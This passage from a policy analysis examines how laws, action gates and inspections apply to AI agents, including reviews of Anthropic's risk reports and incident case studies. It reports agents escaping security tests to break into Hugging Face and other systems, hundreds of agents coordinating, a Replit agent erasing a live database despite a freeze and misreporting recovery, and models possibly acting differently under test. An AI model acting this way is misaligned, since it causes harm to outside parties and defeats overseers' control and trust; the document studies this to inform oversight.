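The FCA can intervene when a company offers regulated services without authorisation, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. An agent that only explains mortgages may not need authorisation, but it might if it starts arranging them. Companies therefore have to watch how a product changes after launch.

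American bank supervisors have been less specific. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies revised their guidance on the risks of banks' models. Guda and colleagues point out that the revision explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies called "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must manage the risks of these systems through their general procedures.

Singapore gives the most direct advice on single actions. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations set checkpoints that require a person's approval, for example before an agent takes a high-stakes or irreversible action. It is voluntary, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

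| Rule or guidance | What it requires for a single action | Where and when it applies |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 12** | A record | High-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| **AI Act, Article 14(4)** | An ability to intervene | High-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| **AI Act, Article 14(5)** | A check before the action, by two people | Remote biometric identification, from December 2027 |
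| **AI Act, Article 26** | An ability to intervene, and a record | Deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| **GDPR, Article 22** | Human involvement before the decision, or review on request under some exceptions | Significant decisions about people, now |
| **US credit law** | A record that supports accurate reasons | Refusals of credit, now |
| **FCA statement** | Control in real time, by means the firm chooses | Regulated UK financial firms, now |
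| **Singapore's framework** | A check before high-stakes or irreversible actions | Voluntary, now |

### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, technical standards and company policies to find which contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service. Perez counted powers for an authority to order a halt, duties for a company to carry one out, and requirements to build in the ability to halt. Only seven contain any of these: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

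Most of the seven act on a service or on somebody's right to use it. Under the California act, for instance, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the system's ability to label AI-generated content. Only three of the laws provide a way to stop a system in operation:

- In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or limb. The company may refuse for good cause. Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government could work in a real emergency.
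- In Vietnam, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Authorities can also order a suspension themselves.
- In the EU, the deployer and its human overseers control the stop. No public authority may use it.

Perez counts enacted laws even if they have not taken effect. These include the EU's operational stop, which is not yet in effect because of the Digital Omnibus, so only the Korean and Vietnamese provisions apply in December 2026.

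A law can pass this test by requiring only a stop, which is not a gate because somebody has to notice a problem before using it. The number of laws that require gating could therefore be even smaller. But the survey excludes laws on activities that predate AI, such as vehicle codes. It would omit a banking or medical rule that required a check before each transaction or treatment, even if the rule also covered agents.

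Stopping an agent is also harder than stopping a single machine. Perez identifies six places where somebody could halt an agent, including the model, the agent's access to its tools, the servers and the power supply. Different companies often control these places. If the provider stops the model, tool calls the model has already issued may still go ahead. If the deployer cuts off one tool, the agent's program may try another. None of the forty instruments provides for a halt at several of these places at once.

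The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would create a broader power, but Congress has not passed it. Large developers would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access and shut systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after certain incidents. Perez calls the bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

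### Does the AI Act fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act is poorly suited to agents. They say it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each duty has an obvious owner. These assumptions hold less well for agents, which adapt as they work, use outside tools and depend on several companies. The Act's tests of accuracy, consistency and robustness also provide little evidence of whether an agent will carry out a long task reliably. Its oversight rules require people to supervise systems that are meant to work largely without them.

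They also criticize the institutions that apply the law. Authorities examine systems only intermittently, although agents act continuously, and governments struggle to pay for the necessary expertise. Companies help write the standards that give the Act detail, and they have wide discretion under it. For example, a provider that signs the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models promises to withhold or withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable, but Perez notes that the provider decides whether the risks are acceptable.

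The European Commission considers the existing rules sufficient. In September 2026 a spokesperson said that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, Soares reports. The Commission argues that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist but thinks the AI Office still needs political backing, money and technical expertise to use them.

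Nannini and colleagues take a position between the two. The Act does not mention agents because its drafters chose to define AI systems without reference to a particular design, and agents meet every part of that definition. But Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts during use and nobody can trace the changes. By early 2026, the AI Office had also published no guidance specifically on agents.

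These views conflict less than they seem to. The Commission is mainly defending its powers over model providers, which are strong under Articles 91 to 93. Much of the criticism from Gardhouse and colleagues concerns what agents do in operation, and the text supports that part of it. The duties that apply most directly to an agent's actions are postponed, leave out many agents that handle money or software, and rarely require a check before the agent acts. More staff at the AI Office would not fix this, but legislators could by requiring prior approval for certain irreversible actions in any sector. The rule on biometric matches is a precedent for such a requirement.

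### Are internal tests exempt?

A separate dispute concerns agents that cause harm before their developer releases the model. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system is put on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this exempts internal tests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around events such as "placing on the market". A model that escapes from a test may have affected real systems without ever being a product.

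The Commission, however, takes the view that duties run from the start of training. This suggests that some testing is covered, since the duties would mean little if all of it were exempt. But the Commission's view can be reconciled with an exemption for testing in a way that favours the companies. The duties might apply only to models that eventually reach the market, and then cover their earlier development too, so a model that its developer tested and abandoned would be exempt.

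The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. A test fits this definition poorly if the agent was supposed to stay inside a sealed environment but broke into another company's servers, so the exemption may still apply.

Even if the Commission won the argument, it would need a suitable remedy. It cannot withdraw or recall a model that nobody has released. Pandit adds that a provider can say it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. Mitigation measures would be more useful, such as a requirement that any model under test reach the internet only through a gate. Under Article 93, the Commission could request such a measure only after evaluating a model and finding serious grounds for concern, so the request would come too late for the test that prompted it.

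## How much can an inspection after the fact find and change?

An authority that can order a provider to correct or withdraw a model still has to find out what is wrong with it. Inspectors work mainly from logs, the provider's internal reports, tests and interviews with staff. They learn different things from each, and outside reviews of Anthropic in 2026 include examples of all four.

### What an inspector works from

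Logs can show what an agent did if someone searches the right ones. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are full records of a model's runs, and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search left out some transcripts of models that also had internet access. Staff found the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The omitted transcripts contained a fourth case, from January.

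Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. It found the same four cases but no others as serious. This is much more reassuring than the first search, although it relies on Claude to judge other Claude models. An inspector should therefore ask how a company chose its logs before relying on its findings.

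Inspectors can learn from internal reports what the company believed and how it reached its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse. It agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

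The internal version of a report may also be less confident than the public one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but few readers would have guessed from it that the figure was so close to two.

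Tests show how a model behaves in conditions that the inspector chooses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran 43 times with Claude Mythos 5. In nine of those runs, or 21%, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally available models. The result is good evidence of what the model may do without those safeguards, but it does not measure how often the model would take such actions when used by ordinary customers.

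An inspector can use interviews to learn the reasons for decisions that nobody wrote down and to find out which records to request. Interviews are less reliable for measurement. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Most of the METR team concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both estimates could be right, because a researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still wait weeks for a training run.

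An inspector cannot usefully interview the agent in the same way. Reed and colleagues note that a model asked for its reasons will produce a plausible explanation, but that explanation need not reflect how it reached the decision.

### When a complete log does not answer the question

Suppose an accurate, unaltered log shows that a purchasing manager approved a €6,200 order on Monday at 10:04, and an auditor wants to know whether she had the authority to do so. The company had authorised her to approve orders up to €10,000, but it may have withdrawn that authority the previous Friday. The log would be the same either way, so the auditor cannot tell from it alone whether she had authority on Monday.

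Janssen turns this into a general test, called evidentiary adequacy. A record can answer a yes-or-no question about particular events only if some procedure could work out the correct answer from the record in every case the question covers. For that, the record needs two things:

- It must connect its entries to the legal categories in the question (Janssen's "typing"). Here, it must identify the manager's click as an exercise of delegated authority and not, for example, as confirmation that she had read a message.
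- It must contain the relationship on which the answer depends. Here, it must link the approval to a grant of authority that covered this amount and was still in force at 10:04 on Monday.

Secure storage can prove that nobody changed the log, but it cannot add facts that the log never held. Janssen also predicts that recording more events of the same kind will help less and less. An auditor can ask the finance department who was allowed to approve what. This works if the department kept dated versions of its approval list, but many companies overwrite the old one.

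Janssen claims only that these two features are necessary. A company could still enter a false authorisation. The test also leaves out questions, such as fairness, that depend on many events. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three groups of experts would judge the same cases from a bare log, a log with links between events, or a full record with both features. There are no results yet. The argument about the manager's authority doesn't depend on the results, but they would help show how often poorer records are enough for experts to judge a case.

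### Seven stages of an accountable action

An inspector may need to trace more than the authority for an action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* follows an action through seven stages, from permission to the chance for someone to challenge it. It examined 63 public sources about agents, 46 of them research papers, and recorded which stages each source clearly described.

| Stage | What an inspector would look for in the purchase order | Sources that clearly described it, out of 63 |
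|---|---|---|
| **Permission** | Who allowed the agent to buy, and within what limits | 17 |
| **Action** | The tool call that placed the order | 40 |
| **Trace** | A record good enough to reconstruct what happened | 37 |
| **Checkpoint** | A point before the order at which somebody could stop it | 6 |
| **Validation** | A check of the result by someone or something sufficiently independent of the agent | 4 |
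| **Recovery** | A way to cancel the order or repair the damage | 2 |
| **Contestation** | A way for an affected person to challenge the order and get a review | 1 |

The stages have to connect for the same action. A supplier whose order an agent wrongly cancelled can't use even an excellent complaints procedure unless it knows that an agent acted and which company is responsible. Validation can also fail if a second copy of the same model checks the work using the same information, because it may repeat the first copy's mistake.

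Most sources mentioned the later stages, but vaguely. For example, 40 of the 63 referred to a checkpoint without making its timing or purpose clear. Research papers often have no reason to discuss refunds or complaints, so some low counts are unsurprising. However, the counts were little better among the 17 other sources, which included technical documentation and governance frameworks. Only one of these clearly described a checkpoint, and none clearly described recovery.

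One person did the main coding, and the researchers chose sources for their detail instead of drawing a representative sample. The counts also cover only public documents, so the companies may have controls they do not describe. An outsider can learn fairly easily what an agent can do, but an inspector will usually need the power to demand internal records to learn who could have stopped it or put things right.

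### METR's review of Anthropic

The most informative recent case of an outside review concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low, whereas six months earlier the company had called it very low. The argument relied on what the models could do unnoticed, on evidence that they had no severe hidden misalignment, and on monitoring and other safeguards.

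METR's reviewers had access only to the internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. For an earlier review of a report on sabotage, METR (2026) had also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In October's review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any of the text. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

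Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They put much less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

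The reason for the low rating matters as much as the rating, because limited ability protects people only until a more capable model arrives, even if the company's safeguards do not change. The report covered models up to July 15, and METR's review appeared more than three months later, on October 20. Reading the review as approval of Anthropic's next model would be a mistake.

METR got far more access for a second project, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From August 12 to October 29, it received test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and spoke to researchers. Anthropic could still decline individual requests. The team's best estimate was twice the earlier pace, but Brinsa reports that 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again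 agreed that the risk from the July models was low. It added that the models might plausibly have already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

This time the public could check much less of the work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made the conclusions harder to verify. A public authority with the power to demand documents could examine the evidence and keep trade secrets confidential. The public would still have to trust the authority, but the provider would no longer choose what the inspector could examine.

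### Does inspection change what companies do?

No experiment has measured whether inspecting AI providers makes agents safer. The best evidence comes from factories and other workplaces.

California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The paper found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business. Inspectors normally go where they expect trouble, so random selection makes these results unusually trustworthy.

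In the earlier example of a company with 100 harmful agent actions a day, a 9.4% reduction would leave about 91, while the gate left 10. But the gate also stopped almost 10,000 harmless actions a day, whereas an inspection requires one visit and blocks nothing by itself. Nobody knows whether the 9.4% figure from California would apply to agents, but it suggests that inspection would be a poor substitute for a good gate where a gate is possible.

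An inspection can also be worthless if the inspector has a reason to overlook violations. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit.

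The researchers changed the arrangement for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't separate the effect of who chose and paid the auditor from the effect of the repeat measurements.

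More frequent inspection may achieve less than better inspection. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment in Gujarat, which doubled the inspection rate at some plants by adding randomly assigned visits. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's ordinary inspections were better at finding the worst polluters, so the extra visits often went to plants with less to correct. Random visits help measure how common a problem is, but a regulator with few inspectors will probably prevent more harm by following up on complaints and incident reports.

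### What carries over to AI providers

The conflict of interest carries over most directly. Anthropic decides whether METR may review its work, what evidence METR receives and, to some extent, what METR may publish. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough to check the company, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

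METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and questioned whether a warning threshold had already been crossed. Neither criticism helps Anthropic, so METR's conduct so far does not resemble that of the old auditors in Gujarat. But a reviewer who depends on a company for access may be lenient in ways that outsiders cannot detect. The Gujarat results are a strong reason to change the arrangement without waiting for proof that it has failed.

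Measurement transfers less well to AI. The researchers in Gujarat could expose a false report by measuring the same chimney again, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Companies also rarely make claims precise enough for an outsider to verify. Even an independent auditor with perfect incentives would have to rely heavily on judgment.

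For narrower questions, an inspector can repeat the measurement. An inspector can compare payments with the rules to see whether a company's agents exceeded their spending limits, or test a gate with planted harmful tool calls. If the gate's catch rate differs greatly from the company's own figure, someone has to explain the difference. Such checks resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat and would be a sensible place for regulators to start.

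A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, just as a plant manager can switch on a filter for the inspector's visit. In its report, Anthropic lists this possibility among the limits of its risk assessment. Logs from ordinary use are a useful check because they record the agent doing real work.

Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so no regulator could repeat the California study on them. But thousands of companies use agents, and a regulator could inspect a random sample of them and compare their later incidents with those at companies it did not inspect. It would first need a reliable count of incidents, which California had for injuries but no country yet has for agent actions.

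### What inspection does better than a gate

Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event becomes ineffective at managing risk when AI acts autonomously, partly because knowledge of the risks is scattered. A developer may keep its model's known failures confidential, and a fault may arise only when one company's model is combined with another's software. This is a good argument against relying on inspection to prevent a particular harm. But scattered knowledge is also a reason to have inspectors, because an authority that can question every company in the chain can put together facts that none of them would otherwise share.

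Inspectors can also find patterns across companies and in actions that look harmless one at a time, such as the discounts at Anthropic's vending machine. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A reviewer can notice a weakness that all four companies share, which a gate at one of them could not do because it would have no information about the other three.

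An inspection can also find failures in the gates themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the failure in its August risk report. A filter that isn't running raises no alarms, so somebody has to compare the traffic it should have checked with the traffic it did check.

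Inspection is also the better tool for standards that call for judgment, such as whether a company took reasonable care. After an OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI published a technical report, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, judged that OpenAI's report offered little about the company's decisions and safety culture, and that the outside investigation was far more revealing. That is one commentator's opinion, but checking a tool call in advance could not have addressed those subjects at all.

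Finally, one correction can affect every later action. The UK AI Security Institute used to give models internet access by default in its hacking tests, and stopped after the incident with Mythos 5. That change applies to every model it tests this way, including future ones. A provider can also supply a corrected model to all its customers at once, whereas a factory inspector has to visit each factory separately.

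An inspection can find a fault without correcting it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents in its models' security tests partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in the safety documents it publishes with its models, but the incidents still happened. An inspector therefore needs the power to order a correction and should repeat the test on the corrected model.

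## In recorded incidents, would a gate or an inspection have come in time?

Perez, whose survey found so few laws with a binding stop, also studied how often anyone stops harmful AI in practice. The study used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents, going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop a set of questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently answer the questions for the other 1,400. Perez fixed the questions before the models began, but set the rules for settling their disagreements after looking at 200 incidents and before applying those rules to the whole set. Perez excluded 187 of the 1,400 incidents because AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

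### How often somebody stopped the system

In 972 of these incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system before the harm was complete. Withdrawing the system afterwards did not count as stopping it. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop because nothing had interrupted the collision.

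In the other 241 incidents, private organisations, such as the developer, stopped the system in 76 cases, government agencies in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. Technical cutoffs inside the system, the mechanism closest to an action gate, stopped it in only 32. Government agencies and courts together made 41% of the stops, so bodies outside the execution path do stop AI systems. But they may act only after serious harm. In 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, which protected later passengers, but only after flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes.

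Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that nobody stopped. In 340 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but either engineers had not built the technology, or it existed and nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it or demand its use. The table divides these 632 incidents first by type of harm and then by the system's autonomy.

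| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share with authority missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economic harm** | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| **Societal harm** | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| **Informational harm** | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| **Physical harm** | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **Non-agentic systems** | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| **Systems that assist a human decision** | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| **Agentic systems** | 5 | 30 | 14% |

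For most harms, these figures suggest that new legal powers would help more than new engineering. The figures for agents suggest the reverse, but they are weaker support for building gates than they seem, because of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. A car that cannot recognise a hazard in time poses a different problem from an agent that sends a payment, because engineers can already put a check at the agent's tool call.

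In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Corrected for chance agreement, the scores are 0.46 and 0.32. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, most of them hard, and changed the answer in five. The split between missing authority and missing technology has no agreement score, and it depends heavily on Perez's decision to count deepfakes and similar content on platforms as cases of missing authority, although reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible. Classifying them differently would lower the percentages in the first three rows. The finding that most systems were never stopped is more robust. When Perez resolved the disputed cases the other way, the share rose from 80% to about 86%.

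Nobody can use this database to measure how well gates work. It accepts near misses, but prevented harms are less likely to reach it, because a journalist usually has nothing to report when a gate holds a payment and a manager refuses it. Incidents in which a gate was absent or failed are therefore probably overrepresented.

The three cases below allow a closer look at timing. In each, it matters whether the harmful step was visible before it took effect, whether a gate was in place, whether a rule could have identified the step, and what later scrutiny added.

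### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26 and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
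| **June 27** | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff trace it to a hacking test, and the on-call team advises that the test need not stop. |
| **July 5** | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service. They take it offline. |
| **July 7** | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests. |
| **July 8** | Agents reach the public internet. |
| **July 11–13** | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
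| **July 16** | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and contained an attack by an unknown party. |
| **July 19–20** | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents with the attack. |
| **July 21** | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible. |

Hugging Face detected the attack with software that uses language models to sort security alerts. It removed the intruder and informed law enforcement without knowing who was behind the attack. OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's staff and agents with stopping the activity. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It made the connection on July 20, nine days after the break-in began.

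Hugging Face could stop the agents only on its own servers. OpenAI's hacking tests continued, and in a separate test on July 19, agents running on a different internal model used material left behind by the earlier activity to gain administrator rights over part of OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI did not shut down all work with the main model behind the attack until July 25.

A gate could have checked the harmful steps before they ran, because the agents acted through tools that OpenAI supplied. A suitable rule could have been simple, such as forbidding test agents from contacting another company's systems. OpenAI had network controls meant to enforce such a limit, but they did not cover every route. It had no working check on individual tool calls because it had switched off the safeguards used in its products to measure the models' full abilities.

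Afterwards, OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on records of the incident. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI has an interest in this result, and did not report with it how often the reviewer wrongly blocks acceptable actions. Because the test used records, it also couldn't show whether a live agent would have responded to a refusal by trying something else. Still, the attack required a long series of harmful actions, so a gate that blocked most of them would probably have prevented it or at least slowed it down.

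OpenAI also says that its current monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning and has since been extended to more of its research, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Both steps together should take no more than an hour, so with a day's warning they would have been fast enough if staff had followed them.

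Events in June give some reason to doubt that staff would have stopped the break-in. Two weeks before it, they received a genuine warning, identified its source and let the test continue. They intervened after a second warning, but the tests resumed within two days. In the terms of Perez's study, a stop seems to have been available but not used. A gate that refused outside connections by default would not have depended on how anyone interpreted an alert.

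An outside inspector who read the June alert would have had good reason to ask for a halt, but a routine visit would have come in time only if it fell within those two weeks. Incident reports might have brought an official in sooner. If the compromise that staff found on July 5 had been reportable under the two American state laws, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 8, three days before the break-in, and California's 15-day deadline on July 20, a week after it ended. However, New York's law was not yet in force, and neither law lets an official halt a test.

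According to Soares, OpenAI failed to file a report under the AI Act about an incident in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. A prompt report might have given the European Commission an earlier warning and could have led to questions in June, although the Commission had no power to enforce these rules until August.

The incident also included a false block. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attacker's commands, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own servers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A company without such a model might have needed days.

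### What the investigations added

OpenAI first described a single system that strayed while pursuing its test goal, but Perez notes that later reports replaced that account. METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of the agents joined the attack. Nobody could have learned this by examining a single tool call.

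Public authorities moved more slowly. On August 3, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), told Reuters that it was monitoring developments. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October the ICO had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of agents. An ICO director said that the autonomy of agents "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO had also just obtained changes, or promises of changes, in how ten developers handle personal data. That took two years, but the changes affect everyone whose data those companies hold.

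California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16, four months after the attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of endangering the public and misleading it about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If that is right, the investigation uncovered more than 50 incidents that outsiders could not have found.

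California accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of the full set of incidents, Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general's office.

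Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. A court could count violations in different ways, but if it counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, and such an order could affect every later test.

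The suit may also make it harder for other companies to claim that similar harm was unforeseeable. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general argument about companies that deploy agents. Negligence law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens. Once agents are publicly known to have exceeded their instructions and done irreversible damage, a company should expect that its own agent might do so too. This partly answers the worry that penalties cannot deter companies from harms they could not predict, because a company that cannot predict an agent's next step may still have been warned that the agent needs limits.

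Stanciuc reports that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in the EU could begin as early as December. That would be five months after the attack on Hugging Face, and the cases would only be starting.

### A coding agent and a live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. By his public account, he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that erased the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It told him he could not restore the data, but he did so with Replit's rollback feature.

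Replit's software had to execute the agent's command, so the command was visible before it took effect. But nothing stopped it, because the freeze existed only as an instruction to the model. The erasure also happened far too quickly for anyone reading logs to prevent it.

A gate could have caught the command with a rule, such as one requiring the owner's approval for any change to the live database during a freeze. The gate would need a reliable way to tell which database a command affects, which is difficult if the agent can hide the operation in a script, intentionally or not. Replit could have avoided that difficulty by giving the agent access only to a test copy. Either measure would probably have saved the data. This judgement is fairly safe because neither measure depends on recognising bad intent or weighing competing interests.

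Human approval might have worked better here than it did with Anthropic's paid testers, most of whom approved a dangerous command. Lemkin had imposed the freeze himself, so a request to alter the live database would have contradicted an order he had just given.

An inspection could also have come in time, because the weakness was in the product's design before the agent ran the command. An inspector could have found it by asking Replit whether its agent worked directly on customers' live databases. Instead, a customer's complaint exposed it after the accident. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That change protects other customers too, which restoring Lemkin's records did not do.

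### An order aimed at foreign users

In the third case, a government stopped two models before anyone had publicly shown any harm. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered with fewer safeguards to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. In Fable 5, classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

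Three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those it employed, so the company withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. Even American defenders lost a tool that Anthropic had supplied for protecting their systems. Fable 5 returned worldwide 19 days after the order.

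A check was already in place, although it applied to users' requests and not to an agent's actions. The government objected that somebody had demonstrated a way around it. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. No particular harmful step became public, the government disclosed no specific security finding, and the order remains unpublished. Outsiders can't judge whether the order came in time because they don't know what it was supposed to prevent.

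Koch's test requires that software be able to obtain the necessary facts beforehand. The order's rule was precise, but it fails this test because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. Nationality was also a poor guide to danger, since the rule covered a foreign engineer at Anthropic who had no interest in the bypass but not an American who intended to use it.

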